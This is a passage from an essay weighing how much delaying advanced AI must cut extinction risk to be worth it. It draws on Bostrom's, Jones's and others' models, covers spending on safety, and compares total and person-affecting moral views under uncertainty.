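| Society, as another participant guessed | 0.01 |
| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1 |
| People alive today, 60 years of life after AI, Bostrom's death rate | 0.3 |
| People alive today, 1,400 years, actual death rate | 0.5 |
| People alive today, 1,400 years, Bostrom's death rate | 1.9 |
| Barnett | Between 0.1 and 10 |

(The rows for people alive today assume a 20% risk.)

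Greenblatt's 0.1 isn't quite comparable with the total view's figure. His is the cut in AI risk he would want before subtracting the dangers of waiting, while the total view's is the cut that must remain after subtracting them. On the total view, a year of delay that lowered AI risk by 0.1 points but raised nuclear risk by 0.1 points would achieve nothing.

The highest and lowest calculated figures differ by a factor of about 19 million, but people who disagree about delay may disagree mostly about how much it would reduce the risk. Greenblatt thought a well-timed pause of five years could easily halve it. If the risk started at 20%, such a pause would almost exactly break even for existing people in Bostrom's model, and at the actual death rate it would add nearly 100 years to their life expectancy. The participant who favoured speed doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce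 the risk by more than a tiny amount. If Greenblatt is right, hardly any position in the table gives a strong reason to refuse the pause. If a year of delay removes only a thousandth of a percentage point, only the total view still supports it.

### Would a 1% rule end humanity?

Habryka objected to people who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 1%. He argued that anyone who acted on this consistently would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for speed, and humanity would probably be extinct within a century. The arithmetic is right, since at a 1% risk per year the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

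The reply was that people can't make this trade every year. Once they have launched advanced AI, they can no longer give up safety to launch it earlier, and few other technologies offer a similar trade, so the rule only determines when they take a single gamble.

That gamble could still be very large. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, waiting another year when the risk is 20% lowers it by one percentage point, so the rule permits a launch at 20%. If safety work removes only 2% a year, the rule permits a launch at 50%. Habryka's objection is also stronger against someone who would apply the same rate to every dangerous technology, because then the gambles would accumulate.

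Even this rule might require more caution than the world is likely to show. The person who replied to Habryka thought the rule would probably justify delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years, and put the chance of a response on roughly that scale at around 7%.

### The same forecast, different launch dates

People who agree on every forecast can still want very different launch dates. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. On the total view, it is best to wait about 33 years, until the launch risk is about 2%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

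In Bostrom's model, with safety progress of 5% a year and a risk of 10%, launching immediately is best for people alive today. The same is true at any risk below about a third. Using the actual death rate lowers that threshold to about 13%, which is still above 10%.

Each side would lose a lot by following the other's plan. In Bostrom's model, waiting 33 years would reduce the average person's expected remaining life from 1,260 years to about 600, because more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch. Launching today would leave the total risk almost five percentage points higher, which on the total view is as bad as losing almost 5% of the entire future.

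### How much risk is wealth worth?

Barnett expects AI to bring faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. An economic model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, suggests that the medicine matters far more than the rest. Jones asks what one-off risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. It should go ahead if the risk is below

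1 − U₀ / U₁

where U₀ is the total welfare it can expect without AI and U₁ is the total with AI if nothing goes wrong.

The answer depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so wealth can make life better without limit. When γ is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling, however rich people become. Jones starts from an estimate that a year of life is worth about six times the average American's annual consumption. With γ at 2, a year at today's standard of living is then worth 6 units, and a year of infinite wealth is worth only 7.

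The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their value isn't subject to the upper limit on the benefits of consumption. An extra year of life is the same kind of good as not dying in a catastrophe, whereas each additional dollar benefits a person less as they get richer. Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that a planner acting for humanity would often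 rather not develop transformative AI if some risk of extinction remained, unless the benefits of wealth had no upper limit.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2), as the astronomical waste argument would lead us to expect. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

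Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever, so his result doesn't contradict Bostrom's argument for safety over speed. Never building AI would deprive every later generation of longer lives, whereas a year's delay would deprive them of one year's worth. Jones says that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and that his calculations apply from then on. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which some pause was better than none.

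We can calculate the required cut in risk by letting the society in Jones's model wait a year, with a 20% risk, γ at 2 and his usual discount rate. If AI brings only faster growth, the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.26 percentage points, which is close to the figures for existing people with modest life extension.

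### Paying for safety

We can also compare delay with other ways of helping people by valuing it in dollars. One rough calculation posted online assumed a 10% risk of extinction and a population of ten billion, so each day of delay adds a billion days of life in expectation. At 50 cents per day of life, about what effective global health charities pay, a day of delay would be worth half a billion dollars. But the calculation leaves out the roughly 170,000 people who die each day. If AI would have given each of them just 20 more years, delay loses slightly more days of life than it gains.

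Spending on safety reduces risk without delaying cures from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI is coming and asks how much of national income should go toward making it less dangerous. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

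The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over the next decade, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. People who care only about themselves should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk were only 0.1%, or if the same money had a fifth of the effect, they should spend nothing.

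Since the true values are unknown, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk ranging from 0 to 2% and a wide range for the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Valuing one future generation as much as the present one raised the average to 18.4%. As Jones told Gilson (2026), the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

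These results rest on guesses about effectiveness, as Jones acknowledges, and no one has shown that the field could use hundreds of billions of dollars well. But they do show that a person doesn't need to care about future generations to want far more safety work. Someone who rejects a year's delay because too many people would die waiting can still support the spending, and if the spending works, it also makes any delay more useful.

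### Choosing when unsure between the views

Many people are unsure whether to accept the total view or a person-affecting one. One way to choose between options under this uncertainty is to multiply each option's value according to each theory by our credence in that theory (the probability that it's true, in our view), add the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest sum.

Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the total view and 90% to the view that only people alive today count. They are considering a year's delay that would cut the risk from 20% to 19.9%.

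- If only people alive today count, each of them gains 1.4 years of life from the lower risk and loses 7.5 from everything else, at the actual death rate. Over 8.2 billion people, the net loss is about 5 × 10¹⁰ years.
- On the total view, with Bostrom's biological population and a billion-year future, the gain is about 10²⁹ years.

The expected value is 0.1 × 10²⁹ − 0.9 × 5 × 10¹⁰, or about 10²⁸ years in favour of delay. The person-affecting view has nine times the credence but barely changes the result. Delay would still have the higher expected value if the credence in the total view were one in a quintillion (10¹⁸). Even if humanity never left Earth and its population stayed at 8 billion, a credence of about one in 160,000 would be enough to favour delay.

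Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* that this pattern is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value across moral theories increasingly favours what the total view recommends, even for someone who thinks that view is probably false. The same is true of critical-level views, on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a set level.

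The result doesn't always favour delay. If the year raised the risk by 0.1 points, the total view would dominate just as completely, but against delay. If the year left the risk unchanged, it would be a loss on both theories, whatever the credences. On a critical-level view, survival could even be bad if most future lives fell below the critical level. Someone who gives that pessimistic theory more credence than the total view, with equally large stakes on both, would get the opposite answer to the total view's.

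Some people see this dominance as a reason to reject the method, because a theory can prevail just by assigning higher stakes. The calculation also assumes that a year of life is worth the same amount on both theories, but neither theory provides a way to make that comparison. If we instead rescaled the theories so that each had the same amount at stake in this decision, the person-affecting view would outweigh the other by nine to one.

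One alternative is an imagined moral parliament, where each theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the discussion of his paper on timing, Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting perspective might be one caucus in such a parliament. With 90 delegates for people alive today and 10 for the total view, a simple majority would reject the year's delay in the example.

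Bargaining could give the total-view minority more of what it wants. Its delegates care enormously about risk and hardly at all about losing a few years, so they could offer to support generous funding for ordinary ageing research, which would reduce deaths during the wait, in return for a longer pause. On Jones's figures, the majority should probably vote for large safety budgets even without a bargain.

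In the forecast behind the 33-year wait, most of the risk reduction comes in the first ten years, so a compromise is possible. About 8% of people alive today would die during those ten years, but because the launch would also be safer, average life expectancy would fall by only about 4%, from 1,260 years to 1,210. Ten delegates out of a hundred might not get the full ten years, and the outcome would depend on bargaining rules that nobody has settled. They would still have more influence than in a simple vote, and the other ninety would have more influence than they do when we maximise expected value.
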